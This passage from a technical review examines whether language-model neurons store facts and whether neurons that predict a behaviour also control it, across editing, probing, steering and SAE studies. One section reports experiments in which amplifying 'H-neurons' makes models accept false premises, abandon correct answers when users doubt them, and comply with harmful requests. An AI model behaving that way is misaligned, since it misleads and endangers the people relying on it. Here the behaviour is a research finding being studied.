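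### Different neurons for different phrasings

If a neuron stores a fact, it should matter however the question is phrased. Dai and colleagues therefore keep only the neurons that many phrasings share, but this doesn't show how many they discard. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured the overlap in *Knowledge Localization*. For each fact, they collected the neurons found for any of its phrasings and calculated the share found for more than one. They counted a fact as inconsistent if this share fell below a fixed cut-off. Three attribution methods all classed 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but even for the facts above it in LLaMA3-8B, less than a fifth of the neurons were found for more than one phrasing.

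They then set the write vectors of one phrasing's neurons to zero. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, the edit scored 0.34 out of 1 on the phrasing used to find the neurons and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons of all phrasings together raised the score on other phrasings of inconsistent facts to 0.40, but also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

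Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact. In their account, attention selects which neurons to use for a particular wording. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores, the activations of the knowledge neurons for that wording fell, while those of other neurons changed little. This supports the view that attention controls whether the neurons become active. The same result would also be expected if the neurons were amplifiers, which depend on attention to bring them the answer.

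### Several sets of neurons for one fact

The same group had already suggested how neurons could store a fact even if changing them has little effect. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) describe *degenerate knowledge neurons*, different neurons or sets of neurons that store the same fact, so that any one of them is enough. They prefer "degenerate" to "redundant" because each set may also store facts that its counterpart doesn't. Testing every possible subset would take too long, so they searched only for pairs of neurons, in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT.

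Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to larger sets in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*. They grouped knowledge neurons by the strength of the weights connecting them, then kept the groups that could each express the fact on their own. When they suppressed some of these groups but left at least one active, the answer's probability generally fell by less than 20%. It fell by about 40% to 60% when they suppressed all the groups.

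The experimenters selected groups of neurons because they could substitute for one another, so the pattern doesn't show how often facts are stored this way. The idea of backup sets also makes the storage thesis harder to refute, because one can attribute any failed ablation to a backup nobody has found. To support that explanation in a given case, an experimenter has to find the backup set and show that removing both sets has the predicted effect.

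Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on altered versions of the facts and recorded which neurons' weights changed most. The overlap with the degenerate neurons was 80.34% in GPT-2 and 81.95% in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 3.19% and 0.59% for random neurons. They take this as evidence that models learn new facts through these neurons. Part of it follows from how training works, however. If $m$ is the output of an MLP block and $L$ is the training loss, the gradient for a write vector is

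$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = a_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}$$

at each token position. Training therefore changes the write vectors of strongly active neurons most, and attribution scores, which also grow with the activation, favour the same neurons. An overlap well above that of random neurons would appear even if the neurons had never stored the old fact.

### Common features instead of single facts

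Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that one can't localise single facts, only what many examples have in common. They phrased each of 1,000 facts in five ways and searched for knowledge neurons in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The neurons for two phrasings of the same fact overlapped by 37.3% according to their main results, although their introduction gives 27.5%.

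They also repeated Dai and colleagues' interventions with random neurons as a control. Doubling the knowledge neurons raised the answer's probability on 85.1% of prompts, and doubling random neurons raised it on 72.3%. Setting knowledge neurons to zero lowered it on 72.4%, and setting random ones to zero lowered it on 82.6%. So the direction of the change hardly distinguishes knowledge neurons from random ones in this model. These figures don't measure the size of the changes, which could still have been much larger for knowledge neurons.

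Huang and colleagues identified *commonality neurons* by averaging attribution scores over hundreds of examples of one type, such as school mathematics problems, and keeping the neurons with extreme averages. When they did this separately for two halves of a mathematics dataset in Llama2-7B, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 96.42%, and they made up only 0.14% of the model's MLP neurons. Erasing the neurons found with an emotion-classification dataset cut accuracy on that task from 17.6% to 3.4%, while erasing random neurons lowered it only to 17.5%.

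The gap between 37.3% overlap for facts and 96.42% for skills exaggerates how much the two differ. Each skill score is an average over hundreds of examples, so it is stable, while each fact score comes from one phrasing and is noisy. Skills would therefore show a higher overlap even if facts and skills were equally localised. A fair test would split many phrasings of one fact into two halves, as with the skill examples, and average the scores within each half.

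The neurons also probably don't correspond to particular skills. Erasing the neurons for mathematics lowered accuracy on film-review sentiment by 37 points, while erasing those for emotion classification lowered it by 36. Huang and colleagues attribute the overlap to requirements the tasks share, such as understanding language and answering multiple-choice questions. Their results are evidence that small groups of neurons matter for many prompts, but not that a group holds one specific ability.

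### Does finding a fact tell one where to edit it?

Researchers assumed that a successful edit would confirm that a search had found where a fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* for whole MLP layers in GPT-J, using 652 facts the model got right. They located each fact with causal tracing.

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal states. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" is 92.3%.
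2. Add noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved MLP outputs at one token position in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the answer those outputs carry.

They then used ROME to insert a false answer at various layers. If editing works best where a fact is stored, the layers with a strong tracing effect should be the easiest to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

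Tracing explained little additional variance partly because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at every tested layer except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, where success varied more. The tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. The strongest relationship appeared when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite the noise, which is almost the same task as tracing.

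The residual stream makes this result less surprising. Suppose that layer 15 adds 5 points to the margin of "Seattle" over "Rome". An edit at layer 6 that leads to 10 points in favour of "Rome" can override it, even though the original information is still in layer 15. A successful edit therefore shows that changing that layer can change the answer, but the fact may be stored elsewhere. This also applies to Dai and colleagues' editing trials, which Hase and colleagues list among the studies that use interventions to validate a location. By the same reasoning, a successful edit elsewhere doesn't prove that the original location was wrong.

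In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found an even clearer case when they edited attention heads to make a 7-billion-parameter model answer more truthfully. A simple edit worked much better at 16 heads selected by probes than at 16 random ones. When they optimised the edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them each worked as well as training the whole model to be truthful. The selected heads had seemed better mostly because the first edit was crude.

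Where an edit is made seems to affect how well it lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) restricted edits to the components that look up facts about a subject. These edits held up better when the question's format changed, and the models were harder to retrain on the unwanted information. This is better evidence of storage than an immediate change in the answer, because an edit that only overrides a fact leaves it in the model to be recovered. However, the edited components were larger than individual neurons.

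### What a large effect establishes

If setting a neuron to zero greatly lowers the probability of "Paris", then on the prompts tested, the model's answer depends on that neuron's activation. To conclude that the neuron stores the fact, researchers would also have to show that "Paris" was not already in the residual stream before the neuron's block, and that the effect carries over to other phrasings of the fact but not to other facts. None of the experiments on knowledge neurons combines these checks.

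*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that a single neuron can have a specific role. It reports "entity cells", neurons that respond consistently to varied prompts about one person or thing. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one of these neurons stopped the model from recalling facts about that entity but left its recall of other entities intact. For most entities, activating one neuron made the model recall correct facts even when the prompt didn't mention the entity. Results varied between model families, and those for Qwen2.5-7B were the clearest.

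A neuron that responds to every question about an entity more likely identifies the entity than stores each fact about it. Later layers could use that signal to retrieve a birthplace or an occupation. Most of these neurons were in early layers, which fits this explanation. If so, removing the neuron would block access to all of those facts without deleting any of them.

MLP layers could store facts even if no single neuron does. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still describes the work on finding and editing facts as strong evidence that they do. The editing results deserve less weight than that because edits so easily override information from elsewhere, but Guo and colleagues' results on durable edits deserve more. If an individual neuron has a large effect on an answer, that is evidence that the model uses the neuron to produce it, but the neuron could be storing the fact, amplifying it or giving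 access to it.

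## Do the neurons that indicate knowledge also control it?

Recording activations takes much less compute than intervening on every neuron, so researchers often look for neurons that predict something and hope that these also control it. Testing this requires measuring both prediction and control on the same units. The skill-neuron experiments did this for groups of neurons and found that disturbing the most predictive ones lowered accuracy. Most other studies that compare the two properties use attention-head coordinates, directions in the residual stream or very large groups of neurons, so they provide only indirect evidence about single MLP neurons.

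The answer also depends on which neurons a study selects first. Suppose that 1,000 neurons in a model predict the country in a prompt, and that 10 of them strongly affect the model's answer. Researchers who start with the 10 influential neurons will find that all of them predict the country, but researchers who start with all 1,000 will find that 99% have little effect on the answer.

### Encoded and used information

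Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared the two properties in M-BERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the vector that represents a word after a given layer, not MLP neurons. They ranked these coordinates by how much they reveal about a grammatical property, such as tense or gender, using three methods:

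- *Linear* trains a linear probe and ranks coordinates by the size of their weights.
- *Gaussian* fits a normal distribution to the coordinates for each label and repeatedly adds the coordinate that most improves its predictions.
- *Probeless* uses no classifier. It averages each coordinate over the words with each label and ranks coordinates by how far the averages differ.

For small sets of coordinates, the Gaussian ranking was the best for prediction. Antverg and Belinkov then tested which coordinates the model uses, by moving the highest-ranked ones from the average for the current label $z$ towards the average for another label $z'$:

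$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + \alpha_k\,\big(q_k(z') - q_k(z)\big)$$

Here $q_k(z)$ is the average of coordinate $k$ over words with label $z$, and $\alpha_k$ is larger for higher-ranked coordinates, up to 8. An edit succeeds if it changes only the property in question, for example by turning "sleeps" into "slept". The table shows the success rates in the last layer of M-BERT at the point where moving more coordinates brought little improvement, with the number of coordinates moved in brackets.

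| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for reading small sets of neurons but the worst for editing. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes only partly overlaps with the information it uses.

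The size of the difference is hard to judge because the edit favours the Probeless ranking. The edit moves each coordinate in proportion to the difference between the averages, which Probeless also ranks by, so it changes the coordinates that Probeless selects the most. This could also explain why Linear did better than Gaussian, since Linear's selections usually overlapped more with those of Probeless. A fairer comparison would change every set of coordinates by the same amount.

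The choice of intervention mattered even more than the ranking. In layer 2, moving the top 50 Probeless coordinates for Spanish gender changed the predicted word in 49% of cases and changed only its gender in 37%. Ablating the same 50 coordinates by setting them to zero caused errors in 1% of cases and never changed only the gender. From ablation alone, an experimenter would have concluded that these coordinates indicate gender but do not control it.

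### Two rankings of the same units

Kadir and colleagues studied a task in which a model copies an internet address from a record in the prompt. They ranked single output dimensions of attention heads by information gain and, separately, by the effect of setting them to zero. They then built a detector on the dimension with the largest effect and tested it on the original kind of data. They also tested it, without retraining, on internet address records from another source and on trivia questions.

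| Model | Top dimension in the two rankings | AUROC, original data | AUROC of a random dimension in the same head | AUROC, new data | AUROC of the whole-head detector, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same | 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different dimension | 0.665 | 0.633 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different head | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
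| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different dimension | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different dimension | 0.969 | 0.675 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

The rankings are more similar than their top dimensions suggest, which matched in only one of five models. In four models, the dimension with the largest effect was also an excellent detector on the original data. In two of the models where the rankings disagreed, its AUROC was 1.000, so its information gain must have been close to the maximum, and a tiny difference could have put another dimension first.

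Qwen3-8B is the exception, because its most influential dimension was barely better than a random one as a detector. Kadir and colleagues take this as evidence that the head spreads the information over most of its 128 dimensions. The ranking by effect may also have been mostly noise in this model. The model gave the correct answer a log-probability of about −0.0001, and replacing the whole head's output at the last position with its output on a different question lowered this by less than 0.001. The same test had its largest effect, a drop of 0.103, in Qwen3.5-4B, the model in which the rankings agreed. With one run in each of five models, this could be a coincidence, but measuring the effects on the logit margin would help to settle it.

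The new data are a more serious problem for the single-dimension detectors, since three of them fell below chance. An AUROC of 0.285 means that high values went with address records in the original data but with trivia questions in the new data. The dimension still carries information, because reversing its sign would raise the score to 0.715.

Units can still affect the output when a detector built on them fails. Kadir and colleagues also asked the models for a different field in the record, which gives how many seconds a computer may store it. In Gemma-4-E4B, the whole-head detector flagged none of these 200 questions. But when they copied the same heads' outputs into a prompt that asked something else, the log-probability of the correct number rose by 2.54, making that number almost 13 times as likely. Copying the outputs of the same number of random heads raised the log-probability by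 only 0.09.

### Language neurons and task accuracy

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, did study MLP neurons. They selected neurons that are active mainly in one language, or in a few, and tested whether changing them improves a model's performance in that language. Their main selection method first computes how often neuron $i$ has a positive activation in each language and scales these rates to add up to 1. It then computes the entropy

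$$H_i = -\sum_l P_{i,l}\,\log P_{i,l}$$

where $P_{i,l}$ is the scaled rate for language $l$. A neuron that is active only on Hindi text has an entropy of zero, and a neuron that is equally active in all 16 languages has the highest possible entropy.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English examples and then tested it in other languages. During testing, they set the neurons for the target language to a fixed value, such as their average on Wikipedia text in that language. XNLI tests whether the model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD tests whether it can answer questions about a passage. The table gives accuracy for XNLI and the percentage of answers that match exactly for XQuAD.

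| Test and language | No change | Average | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 | 10 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 | 37 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 | 33 |

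No setting helped consistently, and the gains on XNLI were below one point. The results were similar in Mistral Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the language neurons did not help either, and gave about the same accuracy as fine-tuning random neurons.

But these neurons do affect the output, since one setting cut the score for Chinese from 56 to 3. Part of that drop may come from a change in how the model phrased its answers, since a second score, which gives credit for partly matching answers, fell only from 77.5 to 56.1. The researchers couldn't use the neurons to improve the answers, but this doesn't show that the neurons have no control over them.

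The tests also measured something different from what the neurons indicate, since Mondal and colleagues selected neurons that indicate a language and then tested reasoning and reading comprehension. They cite earlier work in which changing a small set of such neurons controlled the language a model writes in, which is much closer to what the neurons indicate. Their own result is evidence against the more ambitious hope that changing neurons that indicate Hindi can make a model better at tasks in Hindi.

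### Planned words

A probe can sometimes predict a word well before the model writes it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested whether such predictions reveal a plan that the model follows. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals the model would choose. The probes did well in some models, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama 3 8B, and less well in others.

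The researchers copied the last-token activations in every layer from a second prompt, which had led to another animal, into the run on the first prompt. This replaced everything the probe could have read at that position, not just the component along the probe's direction. The model then named the second prompt's animal in less than 10% of cases and changed its choice at all in less than 30%.

Since the intervention covered every layer, the result can't be due to a poorly chosen direction. However, the intervention leaves the earlier token positions unchanged, and these still contain the original first sentence. If that sentence suggests a fox, the model can retrieve that information through attention when it reaches the animal's name. The result is therefore good evidence that the last token does not hold a plan that settles the choice of animal, but weaker evidence that the model makes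 no use of what the probe read.

The same study also found units that both indicated a planned word and affected the output. These were *learned features*, the hidden units of a transcoder, a separate network that researchers train to imitate an MLP block with only a few units active at a time. In the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3 14B must write "a" or "an" before "accountant". Features for "accountant" were already active at "is". On prompts where "an" was correct, setting such features to zero lowered the probability of "an". On similar prompts that a model had got wrong, multiplying the features by five raised that probability, while multiplying random active features did not. Changing the features had almost no effect on prompts where the more common "a" was correct.

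Hanna and Ameisen selected these features partly by their output, which makes some influence more likely. A feature qualified if it was active at "is" and either promoted the planned word or responded to it in at least half of its ten strongest examples. But promoting "accountant" doesn't by itself promote "an". When they blocked the features' effects on later features, most of the influence on the article disappeared, so the model was using the planned word to choose the article.

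### Steering along a probe's direction

The most extensive negative result comes from *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which studies directions in the residual stream, each defined by the weight vector of a linear probe. Xun trained probes on six Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) at eight stages of the models' training and on four kinds of task. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from the first stage, at 1,000 training steps, onward.

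Xun then added the probe's direction to the stream, scaled to a length of 1, and measured the change $e$ in the logit margin. For comparison, random directions of the same length were added at the same place. The result is the standardised effect

$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{null}}}{\sigma_{\text{null}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{null}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{null}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random directions' effects. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, $z$ was between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction did no more than a random one. Four of the five exceptions were negative, meaning that the edit pushed the output away from the answer. About two exceptions would be expected by chance alone.

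The edit was very small in its effect, and no combination showed a change of more than 0.016 in the margin. It is natural to suspect that a stronger push would have worked. However, if the output responds roughly in proportion to the edit, a stronger push would not change $z$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin at the edited position, $d$ the number of dimensions, $\lambda$ the length of the edit, and $\theta$ the angle between the probe's direction and $g$. Random directions have effects with a standard deviation of about $\lambda\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt d$, so

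$$z \approx \frac{\lambda\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta}{\lambda\,\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt d} = \sqrt d\,\cos\theta$$

The length $\lambda$ cancels out. The largest Pythia model has 5,120 dimensions, so a direction with a tenth of the greatest possible effect would have a $z$ of about 7. A $z$ below 2 means the probe's direction is almost at right angles to the direction that would change the answer most.

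The edit was sometimes large compared with the stream's typical component along the probe's direction. In the largest model, that component was 0.038 at the first stage and 2.16 at the last. An edit of length 1 was therefore 26 times the typical component at the first stage and a little under half of it at the last, and it had no significant effect at either stage.

Edit size could still matter in two ways. If the models ran in 16-bit precision, a logit of around 10 can change only in steps of at least about 0.008, so rounding could have hidden some effects of this size. The response may also be nonlinear and appear only with a much stronger edit. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat across a range of strengths, which is evidence against this, but does not say which strengths were tested. The small edit is probably not the main explanation for the null results.

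Many of the 48 combinations are also uninformative because the models couldn't yet do the tasks. After 1,000 steps, the largest model's own answers had an AUROC of 0.524, which is close to guessing. A probe that scores 0.990 at this stage is probably detecting something simple about the prompt's wording, and there is no competent behaviour for it to control. The final stage is a better test because the 2.8-billion-parameter model's answers then had an AUROC of 0.968 and the largest model's had 0.909. Yet $z$ was −0.56 in both models. This is a real case of readout without control, although it covers only one direction at one place in each model.

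### Neurons that predict false answers

Some groups of MLP neurons do predict a behaviour and also influence a related one. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that indicate when a model is hallucinating, or giving a false answer as if it were true. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each neuron, they measured the size of its contribution to the MLP block's output at the answer's tokens,

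$$\frac{\lVert a_i w_i\rVert}{\lVert \sum_j a_j w_j\rVert}$$

and trained a linear classifier on these values, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights are the *H-neurons*. They made up less than 0.1% of all neurons in each of six models, and only about nine of the 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B.

On new trivia questions, classifiers built on the selected neurons detected hallucinations with 70.1% to 83.6% accuracy, depending on the model. Classifiers built on the same number of random neurons reached 56.1% to 68.4%. The selected-neuron classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and, in most models, on questions about things that do not exist. In Llama 3.1 8B they failed on questions about nonexistent things, with an accuracy of 43.1%, compared with 50.6% for random neurons.

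To test control, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured how often a model accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, dropped a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor rose, although not always steadily. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit, raising the factor from 0 to 3 makes these behaviors about seven to nine points more common. Gao and colleagues consider simple scaling insufficient for effective control.

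The neurons thus predict hallucination, but changing them affects how compliant the model is. Gao and colleagues connect the two by arguing that hallucination is a form of over-compliance, in which the model answers because the user expects it to. This is plausible, but a more direct test would be to suppress the neurons and see whether the model gives fewer false answers to the kind of question used to find them.

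Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, came closer to this test. They repeated the search with stricter labels in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. In Gemma, the selected neurons still detected hallucinations well, with an AUROC of 0.811 for nine neurons on trivia questions and 0.974 for eight neurons on biomedical questions. The table shows how changing the selected neurons affected the percentage of correct answers.

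| Model and questions | No change | Neurons set to zero | Neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues conclude that these neurons have a significant effect that random ones do not reproduce. But their significance test compares suppression with no intervention, not with suppressing random neurons. Suppressing random neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the drop from the selected neurons. In MedGemma, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a change twice as large as the selected neurons produced. The results are therefore weak evidence that the selected neurons have specific control over the output.

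Accuracy is also an ambiguous measure here. Cavus and colleagues count refusals as wrong answers when they label responses. If this test used the same rule, a model that started admitting it didn't know would score no better than one that kept making things up. Researchers would have to count false answers separately from refusals.

Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma on three datasets, 19 correlated strongly with neurons outside the selection. The classifier could have chosen many of these others instead, and their effects might be larger or smaller.

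### Moving the readout without the behaviour

In *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), Harada and Hamada measured how the same kind of intervention changes a probe's prediction and the model's answer. They used the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire, each of which belongs to one of five traits, such as extraversion. They asked the model to name the trait and used a linear probe to predict it from the residual stream. For both the answer and the prediction, they tried to replace the correct trait with another one.

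For each trait, Harada and Hamada ranked the MLP neurons of Llama 3 8B by how well their activity identified the statements for that trait, and selected the top 30%. They then set the neurons for the desired trait to very high values and those for the correct trait to very low ones. To change the probe's prediction, they did this only in layer 16, where each trait had about 4,300 selected neurons. For some traits, the probe then predicted the desired trait in more than 80% of cases.

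The model's answers were much harder to change. When Harada and Hamada changed 30% of the neurons in the whole model, almost 138,000 per trait, the success rate was about 50% at best. The model often named a third trait instead, usually extraversion. When they changed only the neurons in layer 16, as they had for the probe, the success rate was close to zero.

The neurons in layer 16 write directly into the vector that the probe reads, so a large enough change to them will move that vector across the probe's boundary whether or not later layers use the same direction. This makes the contrast less surprising. Harada and Hamada used the same 60 statements to select the neurons and to test the interventions, so both success rates may be too high. Still, the experiment shows that a changed probe reading is poor evidence of a changed answer. It can't support a claim about single neurons, because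 even partly controlling the answers required intervening on almost a third of the model.

### Learned features with separate scores

Research on steering with sparse autoencoders has gone furthest in measuring separately what indicates knowledge and what controls output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Experimenters steer the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations.

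Researchers usually choose a feature by how closely its activation follows the behaviour of interest. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this with several steering methods and tasks, and the highest-scoring features were consistently not the best choice. Features that resembled a probe's direction often steered about equally well. One reason may be that an SAE can split a concept into several features, so ranking by activation misses some useful ones.

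Features that are good readouts seem to fail as controls more often in some layers than in others. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected the 300 features whose activity differed most between prompts for a task and neutral prompts, then dropped any that hardly changed the output when steered at a fixed strength. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the remaining features in layer 20 and 46% in layer 36 still never responded to steering within the tested range. A researcher who tested only layer 20 would have found that good readouts almost always worked as controls.

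*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature one score for how well it captures patterns in the input and another for its effect on the output. The output score compares the tokens a feature should promote, judging by its direction alone, with the change in the model's predictions when an experimenter steers with it. Few features score high on both, so most features that capture input patterns well are poor at controlling the output.

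The experimenters also used the output score to filter features. After they removed those with low scores, the remaining features were better at making Gemma 2 write about the intended concept than those left after removing the same number at random, even in the model's later layers. Calculating the score requires intervening on each feature, so it can't be used to infer control from activations alone. These results are for learned features, which researchers train to be sparse and easy to interpret. The share of MLP neurons that score highly on both measures could be different.

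## Why do readout and control come apart?

An experimenter runs a model on "The capital of France is" and measures how much higher the logit of "Paris" is than that of "Rome". The experimenter also runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" to get activations for comparison. The table describes three invented neurons in the last MLP block and again leaves out the rescaling before the output layer.

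| Neuron | Activation, France | Activation, Italy | Added to the margin per unit | AUROC for France against Italy | Fall in margin: zero | Fall in margin: value from Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Neuron A separates the two countries perfectly but has almost no effect on the answer. Neuron B has the same activation on both prompts, so it can't be used to identify the country, yet zeroing it removes 2 points of the margin. Neuron C can be used both to identify the country and to control the answer. Replacing B's activation with its value from the Italy prompt (resampling) shows that B contributes nothing specific to France. Zeroing alone would make B look like the most important neuron for France's capital.

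A readout depends only on how reliably a neuron's activations differ between the two prompts, not on the slope $g$, the amount the neuron adds to the margin per unit of activation. The effect of resampling is the same difference multiplied by $g$. In the last block, a neuron with an effect must therefore carry some information about how the prompts differ, but a neuron can carry that information and have no effect if $g$ is zero.

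Even $g$ is hard to compare between neurons. In a gated model, doubling a neuron's input vector $u_i$ and halving its write vector leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This doubles the activation and halves the slope per unit of activation, while every readout score stays the same. A slope such as Zhao and colleagues' NEG therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of units.

If the model has 400 neurons like A, together they add 400 × 0.03 = 12 points to the margin, enough to decide almost any answer. An observer can read the country from just one of them, but an experimenter would have to change a large share of them to control the answer.

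### Readable neurons with little effect

Neuron A has a small slope because its write vector is nearly at right angles to the direction that separates "Paris" from "Rome". In the last block, only this angle matters. In an earlier block, later layers might pick up what the neuron writes. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 that every later component ignores, and found none. So a neuron in the middle of a model is more likely to have a weak effect than none. It may also affect a different output. For example, a neuron that responds to France could affect whether the model names the right currency but not whether it names the right capital.

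Combinations of neurons can have exactly zero effect on the residual stream. GPT-2 Small's MLP block turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space (75%) add nothing to the stream. In Llama 3 8B, which goes from 14,336 activations to 4,096 numbers, the share is at least 71%. For example, two neurons might both have an activation of 3 for France and 0 for Italy, but have exactly opposite write vectors. A probe can read the country from either neuron, even though together they add nothing to the stream. A probe trained on a whole block may rely heavily on such patterns.

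Taken alone, a neuron passes its information out of the block unless its write vector is zero. Two neurons with opposed write vectors can cancel each other, so that their information about France, for example, never leaves the block. Zeroing one of them still changes the output, because the other is no longer cancelled. The ablation therefore shows an effect for a neuron whose information never left the block.

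A single neuron also has little effect on the output when the model has many copies of it, as with the 400 neurons like A. With redundancy or self-repair, removing one of them can even have no measured effect.

Jing Huang and others found some direct evidence that readable neurons can have little effect on output when they tested the descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. As Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, neurons whose activations correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that used the concept.

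### Effects without information

Neuron B has a real counterpart in the first of Yavuz's two studies. That study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 neurons from layers 14 and 21, mainly by how much zeroing them lowered the correct letter's margin over the other letter.

Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The effect of zeroing any subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects, and the subsets kept nearly the same ranking when Yavuz rephrased the questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%. A reader could conclude from these results that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

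Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the margin changed by 1% or less. The activations mattered to the answer but were not specific to Paris, since each neuron's activation was nearly the same on every question. A typical activation had a size of 2.53 and differed from the neuron's average on the other questions by 0.12, or about 5%. If the effect is proportional, removing 5% of the signal should reduce the margin by about 5% of 27%, or little more than 1%.

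The signal's function is less clear. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, including when Yavuz swapped the options. A neuron that promoted the letter "A" would help when "A" is right and hurt when "B" is right, so this one probably works through a later component that selects the correct option. The neuron might signal that the prompt is a multiple-choice question. In that case, its activation would help distinguish multiple-choice questions from ordinary text. Yavuz's result shows only that it does not distinguish one capital question from another.

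The selection method also favoured neurons that are strongly active on every prompt, because it ranked neurons by the effect of zeroing them, which grows with the size of the activation. The neurons that recurred across factual prompts in Balogh's *Darkness Visible* may be a similar case. Yavuz recommends resampling as an additional control, because a comparison with random neurons could not reveal the problem.

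### Neurons that respond to one thing and write another

A neuron's activation can carry information about one thing while the neuron strongly affects something else. To examine how common this is, Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's write vector with its two input vectors, the gate vector $g_i$ and the linear input vector $u_i$. They sorted the neurons of 12 gated models into six classes, treating two vectors as unrelated if the absolute value of their cosine similarity was below 0.5. The table gives one example of each class from OLMo-7B.

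| Class | Write vector compared with the input vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same direction as $u_i$, parallel to $g_i$ | Promotes "review" when the stream already favours it |
| Conditional enrichment | Same direction as $u_i$, unrelated to $g_i$ | Promotes "well" when the stream already favours it, as after "Oh" |
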